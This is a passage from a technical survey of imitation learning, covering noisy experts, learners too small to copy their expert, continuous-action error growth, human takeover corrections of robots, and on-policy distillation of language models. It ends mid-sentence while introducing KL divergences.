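Laskey and colleagues also tried an unreliable expert, whose labels were random 30% of the time. Cloning and DAgger both needed more data than before but still reached the performance of a perfect expert, again at similar rates. But the noise in this test affected only the labels. When human demonstrators press the wrong button, they also change what happens next, so the rest of the recording shows a situation they would normally have avoided.

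Sriraman, Liu and colleagues analyse mistakes of this kind in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026). At each step, their expert follows a correct policy with probability 1 − η and otherwise draws an action from a noise distribution. The learner sees only the noisy expert but has to match the correct policy. The number of recordings cloning needs then grows like (1 − η)^−(H+2). At η = 0.05 and H = 100, this is a factor of about 190. At H = 300, the length of a minute's driving in the lane-keeping example, it exceeds five million. Sriraman and colleagues prove that in the worst case no offline method (one that learns only from a fixed set of recordings) can avoid exponential growth.

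The factor comes from the scarcity of clean recordings. An expert who errs on 5% of steps gets through 100 steps without a mistake in only 0.95^100 of runs, or about one in 170. If a single mistake makes the rest of a run useless as an example, only that one run in 170 shows how to finish the task properly. When the learner acts and the expert only labels, a mistaken label doesn't change the run, so the learner still reaches the later steps. About 95% of the labels there are correct, and with enough runs the errors average out.

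How much interaction saves depends on what the developers can assume about the expert. If the correct policy always takes the same action in the same state, the number of interactive runs needed doesn't depend on the horizon. It is proportional to 1/(1 − α(1 + ρ))², where α is an upper limit on the noise level and ρ is the highest probability the noise gives any single action. With α = 0.05 and ρ = 0.1, the factor is 1.12, compared with about 190 for cloning.

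This guarantee requires α(1 + ρ) to be less than 1, but the learner doesn't have to know the noise distribution. The condition ensures that the correct action is the most likely label in every state, because its probability is at least 1 − α and the probability of any wrong action is at most αρ. If all of the expert's errors in a given state are the same wrong action (ρ = 1), the expert must therefore err less than half the time there. If that wrong action is more common than the correct one, collecting more labels won't reveal the mistake.

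For experts who also choose at random among several correct actions, Sriraman and colleagues assume that the learner knows the noise exactly, which they admit is unrealistic. In this general case, the number of interactive runs needed grows with H²/(1 − η)², while the offline requirement grows with [(1 − η)^−H − 1] / [η(1 − η)]. At η = 0.05 and H = 100, these expressions come to about 11,000 and 3,500, so the interactive guarantee is weaker. At H = 200, they come to about 44,000 and 600,000, so it is stronger. Both expressions leave out constants, so they don't show exactly where the interactive guarantee becomes stronger, but interaction has no proven advantage here on short tasks.

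The algorithm behind the general guarantee, NAIL (Noise-robust Aggregation for Imitation Learning), keeps a weight for every candidate policy. In each round, a mixture of the candidates acts, and the noisy expert labels every state the mixture reaches. It then raises the weights of the candidates that make those labels most probable, after allowing for the noise. A neural network has too many possible settings to give each one a weight, so the experiments instead use ordinary gradient training on the states the learner reaches.

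In one experiment, a small transformer learned to add 31 numbers modulo 7 (keeping only the remainder after dividing by 7) and write the running sum after each number. The noisy teacher replaced each sum with a random digit 20% of the time, and after one wrong sum everything it wrote was random, so only about 0.3% of its recordings were likely to be fully correct. All the methods used the same three million problems, each only once.

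The student learned fastest by cloning when the teacher was clean, but learned nothing by cloning the noisy teacher. Two practical versions of NAIL reached perfect accuracy with the noisy teacher. In one, the student copied a token the teacher supplied at each point in the student's own text. In the other, the teacher scored the student's tokens.

Training on the student's own text wasn't enough, since two standard forms of on-policy distillation also failed with the noisy teacher. They sampled each token from the student's probabilities, so an unlikely token could introduce a wrong sum, after which the teacher's feedback was random too. NAIL always wrote the student's most probable token, which kept more of the text correct. Sriraman and colleagues call their noise model pessimistic, since real teachers can often give useful feedback on text that contains an error. In further tests with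 fewer numbers and less noise, cloning sometimes learned faster from a slightly noisy teacher than from a clean one, perhaps because the teacher's mistakes gave it a wider range of states to learn from.

The other experiment used GSM8K, a set of maths word problems at primary-school level. The teacher was a version of Google's Gemma 3 with a billion parameters, and the student was a version with 270 million that began at 9% accuracy. To make the teacher noisy, Sriraman and colleagues raised its sampling temperature from 1 to 4, which made unlikely tokens more probable and reduced its accuracy from 60% to zero.

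Cloning and standard on-policy distillation also scored zero after training on the noisy teacher's output or feedback. The version of NAIL in which the teacher scored the student's tokens improved on the student's original 9%. Sriraman and colleagues report in their main text that the version in which the student copied the teacher's tokens failed, but in their appendix they report an improvement. All the methods trained on the same 400,000 problems, but an interactive run took about 24 hours and a cloning run about 3. They attribute the difference largely to their hardware and a simple implementation.

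With the clean teacher, every interactive method still did much better than cloning, and the best reached about 40%, so noise can't be the main reason for the gap. The student had about a quarter as many parameters as its teacher, so it probably couldn't represent the teacher exactly.

### Learners too small to copy the expert

When no candidate matches the expert, the counting argument for cloning no longer applies, because every candidate eventually contradicts a recording. If the best candidate disagrees with the expert on a fraction ε of the steps, the general guarantee for cloning contains a term RHε that more data can't reduce. Foster and colleagues prove a bound without the extra factor of H, but only under a stricter measure of how closely the best candidate's whole runs resemble the expert's.

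In Laskey and colleagues' grid simulations, as in the kart game, data from the learner's own states helped a linear model that couldn't represent the expert's policy. However, neither interactive training nor behaviour cloning matched the planner's performance in the grid simulations.

This doesn't always work, however. Laskey and colleagues prove it with a small tree in which a robot makes three decisions on its way down, each time going left or right. The model is so simple that it contains only two policies, "always left" and "always right". If the robot chooses left at the top, it slips onto the right-hand branch with a probability of 1/4. If it chooses right, it always ends up on the right-hand branch. The expert's labels depend on the branch:

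| Branch | Expert's three labels | Disagreements of "always left" | Disagreements of "always right" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left, left, left | 0 | 3 |
| Right | Left, right, right | 2 | 1 |

"Always left" is the better policy. It slips in a quarter of its own runs and disagrees with the expert twice in each of those, for an average of 0.5 disagreements per run. "Always right" disagrees once in every run.

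The learner can choose only between "always left" and "always right", so training amounts to a majority vote over all the labels. Demonstrations contain on average 2.5 "left" labels and 0.5 "right" labels, so cloning learns "always left" once it has enough of them. DAgger also starts from a few demonstrations, but if most of their labels are "right", its first policy is "always right". That policy takes the right-hand branch in every run, where the expert's labels are left, right, right. Every round therefore adds two votes for "right" and one for "left", so DAgger never switches to "always left".

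With one initial demonstration, DAgger starts with the wrong policy 25% of the time. With five, this happens only if at least four contain a slip, which has a probability of about 1.6%. With ten, the probability is about 0.04%. A few more initial demonstrations therefore make this bad start unlikely.

The example is consistent with DAgger's guarantee, which compares the learner with the best policy on the states DAgger collected. On the right-hand branch, that policy is "always right", because "always left" would disagree with the expert twice. DAgger has no regret by this measure, even though it ends with a policy that performs worse when run. A model that could choose different actions in different states would represent the expert exactly and avoid the problem.

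Laskey and colleagues found a similar effect in a simulation with continuous movement. A point mass had to reach a goal, and the expert used one linear rule in most of the space and another in a region where the mass was four times heavier. The learner could represent only one linear rule. The demonstrations stayed out of the heavy region, so cloning learned the rule for the rest of the space and matched the expert. DAgger's early policies strayed into the heavy region, so it had to fit a single rule to labels from both. Over 200 trials, its average performance never reached the expert's.

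In other tasks, the learner's own states are easier to learn from than the expert's. Foster and colleagues describe a two-step task in which the expert's first action follows a very complicated random pattern but the right response at the second step is simple. An offline learner has to reproduce the pattern, because the demonstrations show only what to do after the expert's own first action. DAgger can get the first step wrong and learn to correct it at the second. It needs only a few runs, while the number of demonstrations that offline methods need grows with the complexity of the pattern.

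Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, go further and don't require the learner to copy the expert's actions. They work with the expert's *value function*, the quantity Q(s, a) from the definition of recoverability, with rewards in place of costs. A value function can be much simpler than its policy. If two routes are equally good and the expert chooses between them by some intricate habit, a model of the policy has to reproduce that habit, while a model of the value function only has to give both routes the same value.

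Their algorithm, OVI (On-Policy Value-Based Imitation Learning), never sees any rewards. It has a set of candidate value functions, assumes that the expert's true one is among them, and learns the policy one step at a time, like forward training. For step h, it proceeds as follows:

1. The policies already learned for the earlier steps act, and the expert supplies an action for each state they reach at step h.
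2. The algorithm finds the candidate value function that gives the expert's actions the largest advantage over those of the current policy.
3. It makes the actions that this function rates highly more probable, and returns to the search for a value function.
4. After a set number of repetitions, it averages the policies it has produced and moves on to step h + 1.

This works because the difference in expected reward between the expert and the learner is equal to

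Σ E[Q(s, expert's action) − Q(s, learner's action)]

where the sum runs over the steps and the average is over the states that the learner reaches. The algorithm doesn't know the true Q. But if even the least favourable candidate shows the expert with almost no advantage over the learner, the true Q can't show a large one. The formula also explains why the algorithm needs the expert's answers in the learner's states, as these are the states over which it takes the average.

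The guarantee requires many expert labels. To bring the learner's expected reward within ε of the expert's over a horizon H, the basic version needs a number of labels that grows as H⁵/ε⁴, even if the total reward of a run stays bounded. Doubling the horizon multiplies that number by 32, and halving the permitted error multiplies it by 16. A variant needs only about H³/ε² labels but doesn't reduce the number of runs the learner must do.

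Viano and colleagues also prove that offline methods can't exploit a simple value function in the same way. Suppose going left and going right are equally good first moves in a task, as long as the correct second move follows. The expert always goes left. Two candidate value functions that differ only in which second move is correct after going right can't be told apart from any number of the expert's recordings. A policy that relies only on values goes right half the time, guesses wrong in half of those runs, and so fails in a quarter of all runs. Asking the expert once what to do after going right would identify the correct move.

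To solve this small example, cloning has to memorise the expert's habit of always going left. The general version of the proof has many starting states, and the expert may have a different habit in each. Any offline method then needs a number of demonstrations proportional to the number of states, even though the task has only two steps and two candidate value functions.

To test whether this matters in practice, Viano and colleagues trained experts for four standard control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart. The experts' networks had two layers of 64 neurons, while the learners' had two layers of 2 to 64. Offline methods received ten expert trajectories, and interactive methods received expert labels on ten of the learner's own trajectories. Each test used 50 random seeds.

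Cloning and DAgger both did well on all four exercises with 64 neurons per layer, but got worse as the learner's network shrank. OVI performed best at every size and still did well with two neurons per layer, although the experiments used an approximate version with one policy for all steps. SPOIL, an offline method that also learns value functions, generally deteriorated faster than OVI. DAgger's decline shows that labels on the learner's own states don't compensate for a small network if the learner still has to copy every action. OVI's advantage came from combining those labels with a target that was easier to represent.

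### Continuous actions

When actions are continuous, such as steering angles, even a large network almost never matches the expert exactly. The counting argument for cloning needs runs in which the learner and the expert never disagree, and here there are none. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) point out in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that the result of Foster and colleagues therefore doesn't carry over. Rounding the actions to a finite set restores exact matches but introduces rounding errors, which can also grow over the run.

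They also prove that the growth can be exponential in systems that look harmless. In the tasks they construct, the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially, both without any control and under the expert's control, and the expert's actions change only gradually from one state to the next. Yet in some of these tasks, a learner's error in use over H steps is at least about 1.05^H times the error it could achieve on the expert's states, up to a ceiling that depends on how abruptly its policy can change. That factor is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200.

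In a simplified example of how this can happen, two machines each drift sideways, and the drift shrinks by a tenth at every step if nobody touches the lever. Pushing the lever to the right moves machine A right but machine B left. An expert on machine A answers a drift of x with a push of −0.5x, which leaves a drift of 0.9x − 0.5x = 0.4x. On machine B, the same rule leaves 0.9x + 0.5x = 1.4x, so a drift of one millimetre grows to 29 millimetres in ten steps.

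If the expert never drifts, the recordings don't show which machine the learner has. Leaving the lever alone would be safe on both. Simchowitz and colleagues rule this out by linking the two problems so that a learner can't leave the lever alone and also copy the recorded actions accurately. Whatever the learner does, it then makes one of the two machines unstable. A learner that could ask the expert about a single drifting state would know which way to push.

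The theorem covers every offline method, including reinforcement learning from old logs, as long as the resulting policy depends only on the current state, changes smoothly with it, and adds at most random noise with the same distribution in every state. If the system is unstable when left alone, like a pole balanced on a cart, the lower bound applies to offline policies of any kind. These are worst-case results, and they assume the learner doesn't know how the system responds to actions. A learner that knew this could restrict itself to policies that keep the system stable.

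Simchowitz and colleagues tested several methods on one of their constructed systems. Ordinary cloning with a squared-error loss built up large errors. Diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually removing noise from a random starting point, did better, and better still when they committed to four or eight actions at a time. All the methods eventually did worse than random actions or no action, because the system was stable if left alone.

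Committing to several actions at a time, called *action chunking*, is already common in robotics. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves that it prevents the error from growing exponentially if the system is stable when left alone and the chunks are long enough. In the lever example, suppose that the learner has machine B but plans eight pushes at once as if it had machine A. It expects the drift to disappear quickly, so it plans pushes of 0.5x, 0.2x, 0.08x and so on, all in the wrong direction. The drift first rises to nearly 1.5x, but the later pushes are so small that the machine's own stability shrinks it to 0.86x by the eighth step. A learner that reacted to the drift at every step would have increased it almost fifteenfold over the same eight steps.

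Many robot arms meet the stability condition because the policy only sets the hand's target position, and a fast low-level controller keeps the arm on course. For these robots, chunking is therefore an alternative to interaction that needs no new data.

It doesn't help if the system is unstable when left alone, so the developers then have to change how they record the demonstrations. Zhang and colleagues prove that adding random noise to the expert's actions in some demonstrations is enough, provided that the expert can recover from small disturbances. Like DART, this method records the expert recovering from disturbances, but the noise can have the same strength in every direction throughout, and the developers don't need to run the learner or return to the expert for further rounds.

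This kind of noise changes what the machine does, but the recorded label is still the action the expert intended. The expert mistakes that Sriraman and colleagues studied, by contrast, spoil the label as well as the run.

Demonstrations can also be varied enough without added noise. Simchowitz and colleagues show that ordinary cloning avoids large compounding errors if the expert's states are spread widely enough and the expert keeps the system stable. A learner that is accurate in a wide range of states around the expert's path will usually remain accurate after a small drift.

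Zhang and colleagues compared adding noise to demonstrations with DAgger and DART on two standard simulated robotics benchmarks. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, demonstrations with enough noise produced policies about as good as those from the iterative methods. On Humanoid, which has many more joints, plain noise was more reliable than either. They suggest that DAgger was less reliable because its early policies performed badly. DART, which adapts the noise to the learner's errors, could disturb the expert too strongly.

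## Human corrections of robots at work

In most of the experiments so far, the expert was a program that could compute the right action for any state without taking control. Many robots have no such program and have to learn from a person. People struggle to label states with the right actions when they can't see the effects of their own actions, so robotics researchers have largely replaced labelling with takeovers, in which the person takes control of the robot.

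### From labels to takeovers

*HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) argues that an expert who isn't in control may give worse labels. Suppose DAgger's mixing weight β is zero, so the driver's steering has no effect on the car. The car drifts to the right, and she turns the wheel slightly to the left. When the car doesn't respond, she turns the wheel further, and the recorder stores a much sharper turn than the situation required.

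With a larger β, the expert's actions take effect some of the time, but control then switches back and forth at random from one step to the next. To the driver, this can feel like a delay in the steering. People adjust their driving to compensate for even small delays, so their labels no longer show how they normally drive. The switching can also be dangerous, because two controllers that are each stable alone may become unstable when control alternates between them.

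HG-DAgger, short for human-gated DAgger, gives the expert either full control or none. It starts with a policy cloned from ordinary demonstrations. In each round, the policy drives the car while the expert watches. When she judges that the car is entering an unsafe state, she takes the controls, steers back to safety and hands control back. Only the steps in which she was driving are recorded. After several runs, the developers add these steps to all the earlier data, retrain the policy and start the next round. If the expert takes over twice in a run of 300 steps, for 20 steps each time, the dataset grows by 40 steps, whereas DAgger would have added all 300.

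The proof of DAgger's guarantee doesn't apply to HG-DAgger, so the case for takeovers rests on experiments. The proof assumes that the expert labels every state the learner reaches. In HG-DAgger, she doesn't label the states where she saw nothing wrong, and she steered the car into many of the labelled states herself.

Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a two-lane road where the learner had to weave between stationary cars. Behaviour cloning, DAgger and HG-DAgger all started from the same policy, trained on 10,000 labelled states, and each received about 2,000 more labels in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than the other two. DAgger became unstable in the later rounds, when the learner was in control more of the time, and Kelly and colleagues suspect that the driver's labels had got worse.

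Kelly and colleagues also trained policies on a real car that had to avoid simulated obstacles. Each policy drove about a kilometre on the same five obstacle layouts. The cloned policy left the road six times and hit one obstacle, the DAgger policy left the road once and hit one obstacle, and the HG-DAgger policy stayed on the road and hit nothing. They acknowledge that these numbers are too small to be statistically reliable.

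Takeovers also show where a policy is weak. HG-DAgger trains several networks and records how much they disagree whenever the expert steps in. The average of the last quarter of these values serves as a warning threshold. In simulation, the final policy collided about 12 times as often per metre when it started from states above the threshold as from similar states below it.

These corrections depend on an expert who notices trouble in time. *CubeDAgger* (Kobayashi, 2026) addresses fast-moving robots, for which even a short delay can be fatal and a sudden change of command can upset the robot's balance. The method blends the expert's action with those proposed by several networks, so control never switches abruptly. The expert has to supply an action at every step, as in DAgger, but can feel the effect of each one. In one test, a person needed 30 minutes of interaction to teach a four-legged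 robot to scoop up balls with a net.

Taking control of a robot hand is difficult even when the task is slow. If the operator's hand is open while the robot's is closed around an object, an immediate switch of control makes the robot drop it. The first seconds of the recording may then show the operator matching the robot's pose instead of solving the problem. In *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training*, Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2026) let the operator rewind the robot by up to five seconds, show both hand poses on a screen so that the operator can align them, and blend the commands over two seconds. Rewinding restores the robot's position but not the object's, so they couldn't use corrections for one of their five tasks, rotating a marker in the hand, because rewinding doesn't return a slipped marker to its place.

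The motorised arms in I3L avoid the mismatch by following the robot's movements throughout. *Human-Robot Copilot for Data-Efficient Imitation Learning* (2026) compares similar linked arms with a keyboard and a virtual-reality controller, using the same starting policy and number of runs. Operators collected corrections fastest with the linked arms on both real-world tasks. Keyboards made fine movements unintuitive, and virtual-reality controllers tired operators in work that required millimetre precision.

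### Eight tasks, 100 extra runs each

I3L tests takeovers on a wider range of tasks. Ai and colleagues used three robots: a simulated arm, a real single arm, and a two-armed robot on wheels, tested both in simulation and in real rooms. The wheeled robot's policies started from a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements and has already been trained on data from many robots. The other robots used diffusion policies trained only on the task being tested.

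For each task, Ai and colleagues trained a base policy on 75 or 100 demonstrations. They then added either 100 more demonstrations or 100 runs with corrections. They collected the runs with corrections in four rounds of 25, retraining after each round with HG-DAgger's rule. The table shows the share of test runs in which the robot completed the whole task unaided.

| Task | Setting | Base policy | 100 more demonstrations | 100 corrected runs |
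|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put strawberries in a bowl | Simulation | 53.2% | 55.6% | 92.8% |
| Open a fridge, pick up a radio | Simulation | 39.6% | 30.4% | 90.0% |
| Hang a mug | Real, single arm | 24% | 68% | 92% |
| Insert a peg | Real, single arm | 28% | 48% | 92% |
| Prepare breakfast bowls | Real, on wheels | 4% | 76% | 96% |
| Put books in a basket | Real, on wheels | 12% | 52% | 92% |
| Put popcorn in a microwave | Real, on wheels | 20% | 80% | 100% |
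| Turn on a radio | Real, on wheels | 24% | 56% | 96% |
| Average | | 25.6% | 58.3% | 93.9% |

Corrections outperformed demonstrations by 35.6 percentage points on average, although they added only the steps in which someone had taken over. The real-world figures come from 25 test runs per policy, so the results for individual tasks are imprecise. On the popcorn task, for example, a difference as large as 20 versus 25 successes would arise by chance about one time in 20. But corrections did better on all eight tasks, usually by a much larger margin.

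Part of this gain could come from the corrections themselves and part from collecting them in rounds. To separate the two, Ai and colleagues also collected 100 corrected runs in a single batch, all correcting the base policy, for the two simulated tasks. The single batch raised success from 53.2% to 89.2% on the strawberry task and from 39.6% to 80.0% on the fridge task. The four-round version did better by 3.6 points on the strawberry task and 10.0 on the fridge task, so most of the improvement came from the corrections themselves. The 10-point difference depends heavily on one set of tests. They tested each policy on five sets of 50 random starting conditions, and the single-batch policy for the fridge succeeded in 82% to 90% of runs in four sets but only 54% in the other. Without that set, the difference falls to 3.5 points.

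Repeated rounds reduced the operators' work. Between the first round and the fourth, the time operators spent in control during each run fell by 72% on average, and the number of takeovers fell by 63%. The remaining takeovers were concentrated in the hardest parts of a task, such as gripping both handles of a basket.

I3L equalised the number of trajectories but not the operators' time, which Ai and colleagues didn't measure in full. Their results therefore don't show whether corrections would still have done better than demonstrations given the same number of operator hours.

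In simulation, a person decided when to interrupt the policy and when to resume it, but a planning program with access to the simulator's internal state produced the corrective movements. This makes the comparison between one batch and four rounds cleaner, but human corrections are much messier. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people with experience operating robots supervised a simulated robot on three tasks. They tended to step in when the robot stopped making progress. The human's action had a higher estimated long-term value than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections. Relative to the length of an optimal run, every participant's interventions were less efficient than their demonstrations.

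Ai and colleagues compared only three operators, one of them a novice, on the mug task. Over three rounds, the cumulative share of time the operator spent in control fell from 34.6% to 19.9%, from 16.1% to 11.8%, and from 16.4% to 14.7%. The study measured how much the operators intervened, but not how well their final policies worked.

### Trials in which demonstrations kept up

Other trials show a smaller advantage for corrections, and none on some tasks. In *AutoIntervene*, Tang and Zhi (2026) trained a two-armed robot on seven real tasks, starting with 30 demonstrations per task. They then added either ten more full demonstrations or the takeover segments from ten corrected runs, collected in two rounds of five.

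The ten demonstrations raised average success from 30.9% to 56.0%. With manual takeovers, success was only 45.7% after the first round, when the policy had learned from five corrected runs, but it reached 68.6% after the second. The demonstrations still did slightly better on three of the seven tasks: 60% against 56% for taking apart a pegged object, 40% against 36% for packing a towel in a bag, and 68% against 60% for packing one in a box. Each of these differences is only one or two of the 25 test runs, so the two methods were effectively tied on these tasks. On the other four, corrections did better by 16 to 32 percentage points.

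Operators controlled the robot for an average of 180 seconds per task to make the corrections, compared with about 466 seconds for the extra demonstrations. The correction time again excludes time spent watching. When a program switched control automatically, success rose to 80.0% and control time fell to 123 seconds. Tang and Zhi suggest that people keep control for too long, which adds steps the policy could already handle.

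The starting policy's competence may explain some of the variation. *DreamVLA* (2026) compares three rounds of DAgger with ordinary demonstrations on four simulated humanoid tasks, using a total of 800 trajectories for each method. On two tasks, the starting policy already succeeded in more than half of its runs, and DAgger finished only modestly ahead, at 60% against 54% and 69% against 57%. On the other two, the starting policy never succeeded. Extra demonstrations left the success rate at zero, while DAgger raised it to 54% and 18%.

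More demonstrations can also fail to close the gap with interactive training, even when labels are plentiful. In *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026), a teacher policy labelled states for a robot retrieving objects from a crowded space. With 26,373 labels from the teacher's own runs, the learner succeeded in 66.7% of test scenes. With the same number of labels, but including states the learner had reached, it succeeded in 87.8%. More than four times as many labels from the teacher's runs (111,555) raised success to only 78.8%. Because the teacher was a policy rather than a person, these results do not measure human effort.

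Zhu and colleagues roughly estimated the effort that corrections take. They started from 200 demonstrations per task and added 50 or 100 corrected runs. For the same number of added runs, corrections did better than further demonstrations across the four tasks that allowed takeovers. When the task was passing a marker from one hand to the other, the first 50 corrected runs raised success from 10% to 65%. But 100 corrected runs took about 3.9 hours of work, including resets and watching, while 100 demonstrations took about 2.0 hours. With the same labour, they could have collected almost twice as many demonstrations, which might have narrowed the gap.

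Corrections can also cover the wrong situations. *Learning to Fold* (2026), a report on a prizewinning entry in a garment-folding competition, says its author collected corrections mainly from the hardest starting positions. Most garments in the final round started in easier positions, and the report concludes that some of this effort was wasted.

### Which steps to train on

HG-DAgger discards everything the policy did on its own, which is most of a run once the policy is fairly good. Some of those steps are good examples, but others led to the mistake that the operator had to fix. Ai and colleagues compared four ways of handling them on the two simulated tasks. Each method collected its own 100 corrected runs over four rounds:

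| Training rule | Strawberries | Fridge and radio |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy, no corrections | 53.2% | 39.6% |
| Demonstrations and takeovers only (HG-DAgger) | 92.8% | 90.0% |
| All steps, in their natural proportions | 10.8% | 88.0% |
| Half of all samples from takeovers (SIRIUS) | 78.8% | 71.6% |
| Frozen base policy plus a learned adjustment | 46.8% | 19.6% |

On the strawberry task, training on all the steps left the policy far worse than before anyone had corrected it. Behaviour cloning treats every recorded action as correct, so the policy learned to repeat its own mistakes. On the fridge task, training on all the steps did almost as well as HG-DAgger. Only the fridge policy started from a large pretrained model, so the experiment doesn't show whether the pretraining or the task made the difference.

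SIRIUS, an influential 2023 method, keeps some of the policy's own steps but gives more weight to the takeovers. In this comparison it improved on both base policies, but its results fluctuated from round to round. On the strawberry task it dropped to 37.6% in the third round before recovering. The learned adjustment ended below the base policy on both tasks. Ai and colleagues suggest that some corrections were too large for it to learn.

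*Pixel-UMI* (Liu, Tao and colleagues, 2026) found that training on whole corrected runs worked better than training on the human takeovers alone in two real-world tasks, folding a cardboard box and hanging up a jacket. People first performed the tasks themselves, holding grippers that matched the robot's. The policy trained on these recordings achieved an average task progress of only 6.8%, a measure that gives partial credit for completed stages. After two rounds of corrections, each with 60 corrected runs per task, training on the whole runs raised progress to 79.8%, compared with 69.8% for training on takeovers alone.

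Two features of the experiment may explain why the policy's own steps helped here. First, Liu and colleagues kept only successful runs, so the operator could still repair any mistakes the policy made in them. Second, the original recordings showed how the grippers moved but not what commands a robot would need to produce the same forces. The corrected runs supplied those commands, and using only the takeovers discarded many of them.

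*Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation* (2026) describes a box-folding experiment with a training mixture that drew 80% of its samples from earlier rounds, 10% from the latest takeovers and 10% from the rest of the latest runs. This mixture worked better than training on whole runs or on takeovers alone.

The operator's actions during a takeover also matter. *RaC* (2025) divides them into recovery, in which operators bring the robot back to a familiar state, and correction, in which they complete the part of the task that was going wrong. Conventional takeovers had three to ten frames of correction for every frame of recovery. In RaC, operators recover first and then correct, which lowers the ratio to between one and two.

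RaC also ends the run as soon as the human takeover ends. In simulation, this rule alone made additional data more useful than it was when the policy continued after the takeover, as in HG-DAgger. The proposed explanation is that if the policy continues after a human repair, it enters later stages from states it wouldn't have reached alone. If the run ends there, later rounds collect data from those stages only when the policy can reach them by itself.

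An expert correcting a robot can take over too early. *TimelyDAgger* (2026) compares six fixed takeover times on one drawer-opening task, with the same number of expert actions and the same training settings for each. After training, the policy succeeded 42% of the time when the expert had taken over immediately and 78% when the expert had waited until step 80. An immediate takeover is little more than another demonstration, because the policy has had no time to reach the states its own actions lead to.

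Correcting a robot only after a visible error may be too late, however. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026) compares HG-DAgger, in which people take over after an error, with PHIL, in which they intervene beforehand. On a carrot-cooking task with 20 initial demonstrations, PHIL succeeded in 68% of runs and HG-DAgger in 48%. With 10 or 30 demonstrations, their success rates were equal. PHIL also learns from corrections differently, through preferences, so timing alone may not explain the difference at 20 demonstrations.

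### Adding rewards to corrections

Developers can also handle the policy's own steps by scoring them, which lets them keep a bad step in the data and mark it as bad instead of copying it or throwing it away. HIL-SERL, from 2024, was an early example of combining scores with takeovers. Its robot learns by reinforcement learning in the real world while a person intervenes in real time.

The robotics company Physical Intelligence used a related procedure, RECAP, to train its π*0.6 model in 2025. As Zhu and colleagues describe it, RECAP combines demonstrations, the robot's own runs and human interventions through offline reinforcement learning and *advantage conditioning*. An action's advantage is how much better it is than what the policy would be expected to do in that state. The policy receives the advantage as an extra input during training, and developers later set that input to request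 good actions when the robot is in use. *Learning to Fold* aimed for something similar on a real robot but had no reward model there. As a crude substitute, it weighted each frame according to whether the person or the policy was in control.

Other systems learn from corrections without using rewards. In CR-DAgger, from 2025, a person guides the robot with a force-measuring handle, and a separate network learns what to add to the original policy's actions. RoboCopilot, from the same year, keeps the operator's controls synchronised with the robot so that takeovers are smooth. Ai and colleagues note that RoboCopilot's tests covered transporting parts and a four-stage kitchen task, a narrower range than their own eight tasks. All these methods need time on a physical robot, and *HIL-UMI* (2026) points out that this makes it expensive to collect data from many people and places at once.

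Corrections can steer a policy without retraining it. In *PreferenceFlow* (2026), a separate model learns from interventions which actions people prefer, and guides a frozen policy towards them while the robot works. Average success on four tasks rose from 69% without guidance to 78.5% with 10 intervention episodes per task and 90.5% with 50. Additional episodes helped steadily less, and the last 10 added only 1.5 points.

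Copying sparse corrections can also lead to overfitting. *Hierarchical Residual Policy Learning for Real-World Mobile Manipulation with Sparse Human Guidance* (2026) compares HG-DAgger with a reinforcement learner that trains separate adjustments for the robot's base and arm. Both trained for the same amount of elapsed time. HG-DAgger completed far more training steps, because each reinforcement learning step took roughly ten times as long, but it did not succeed more often.

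Zhu and colleagues measured how much reinforcement learning improves a policy once further corrections help little. On the task of passing a marker between hands, the second batch of 50 corrected runs raised success only from 65% to 70%. They then froze the policy and trained a small network by reinforcement learning to adjust its actions. The operator reset the scene and marked each run as a success or a failure, with a reward of −1 for failure and 0 otherwise. After 150 practice runs, the robot succeeded in all 20 test runs. On the task of rotating a marker in the hand, where corrections were impossible, 100 practice runs raised success from 50% to 100%.

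Every 100 of these practice runs took about 1.2 hours of work. The whole process, including demonstrations and corrections, took 9.7 hours for the passing task and 5.2 hours for the rotating task. With the same hours but no reinforcement learning, Zhu and colleagues reached about 75% on the passing task using demonstrations and corrections, and 55% on the rotating task using demonstrations alone.

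The gain came partly from the reward and partly from how the learner controlled the robot hands. Each hand has 20 joints, but the learner adjusted nine numbers that encode coordinated hand movements. When it adjusted the joints directly, with the same reward and number of practice steps, it finished at 80% on the passing task and stayed at 50% on the rotating task. The tasks lasted only about 30 seconds, and the test conditions were close to those in the training data.

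Reinforcement learning also needed a reasonably good policy to start from. Zhu and colleagues saw little improvement when the starting policy succeeded in fewer than about 20% of runs, and consistent improvement only when it succeeded in more than about half. On the passing task, the policy succeeded in 10% of runs after 200 demonstrations, so corrections had to raise its success rate before the reward could help.

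## Language models taught on their own outputs

Robot operators spent hours watching and steering robots and putting objects back to collect a few hundred corrected runs. A language model can instead learn from another language model, which can score millions of tokens without fatigue. Experiments with model teachers therefore measure the value of on-policy data separately from the limits of human teachers.

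Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a language model on text that an expert wrote, is behaviour cloning in which the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. In use, the model continues its own text instead of the expert's, so a wrong sum in the third line of an answer becomes part of the state for every later line. Each token is one step, so an answer of 2,000 tokens has a horizon of 2,000 steps.

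### How a teacher scores the student's text

On-policy distillation trains the student on text it wrote itself. Thinking Machines repeat four steps:

1. The student answers a batch of prompts, and the program records the probability that the student gave to each token it wrote.
2. The teacher reads each answer and computes the probability that it would have given to the same token at the same point.
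3. The program scores each token by taking the logarithm of the teacher's probability and subtracting the logarithm of the student's. The score is positive if the teacher gave the token a higher probability than the student did.
4. An update makes tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely. The updated student then answers the next batch.

The teacher model scores the student's answers without writing any of its own. It processes a whole answer in a single pass, which takes much less compute than writing one, and it can also score unfinished answers.

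One example is a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The right answer is zero, because they melt, but the student treated the question as plain arithmetic. The words that began a wrong line of reasoning received the largest penalties. The wrong final answer received no penalty, because it followed predictably from what the student had already written.

On average, these scores measure how far the student is from the teacher. Two common measures of that distance are the forward and reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergences. With π_T for the teacher and π_S for the student, they are

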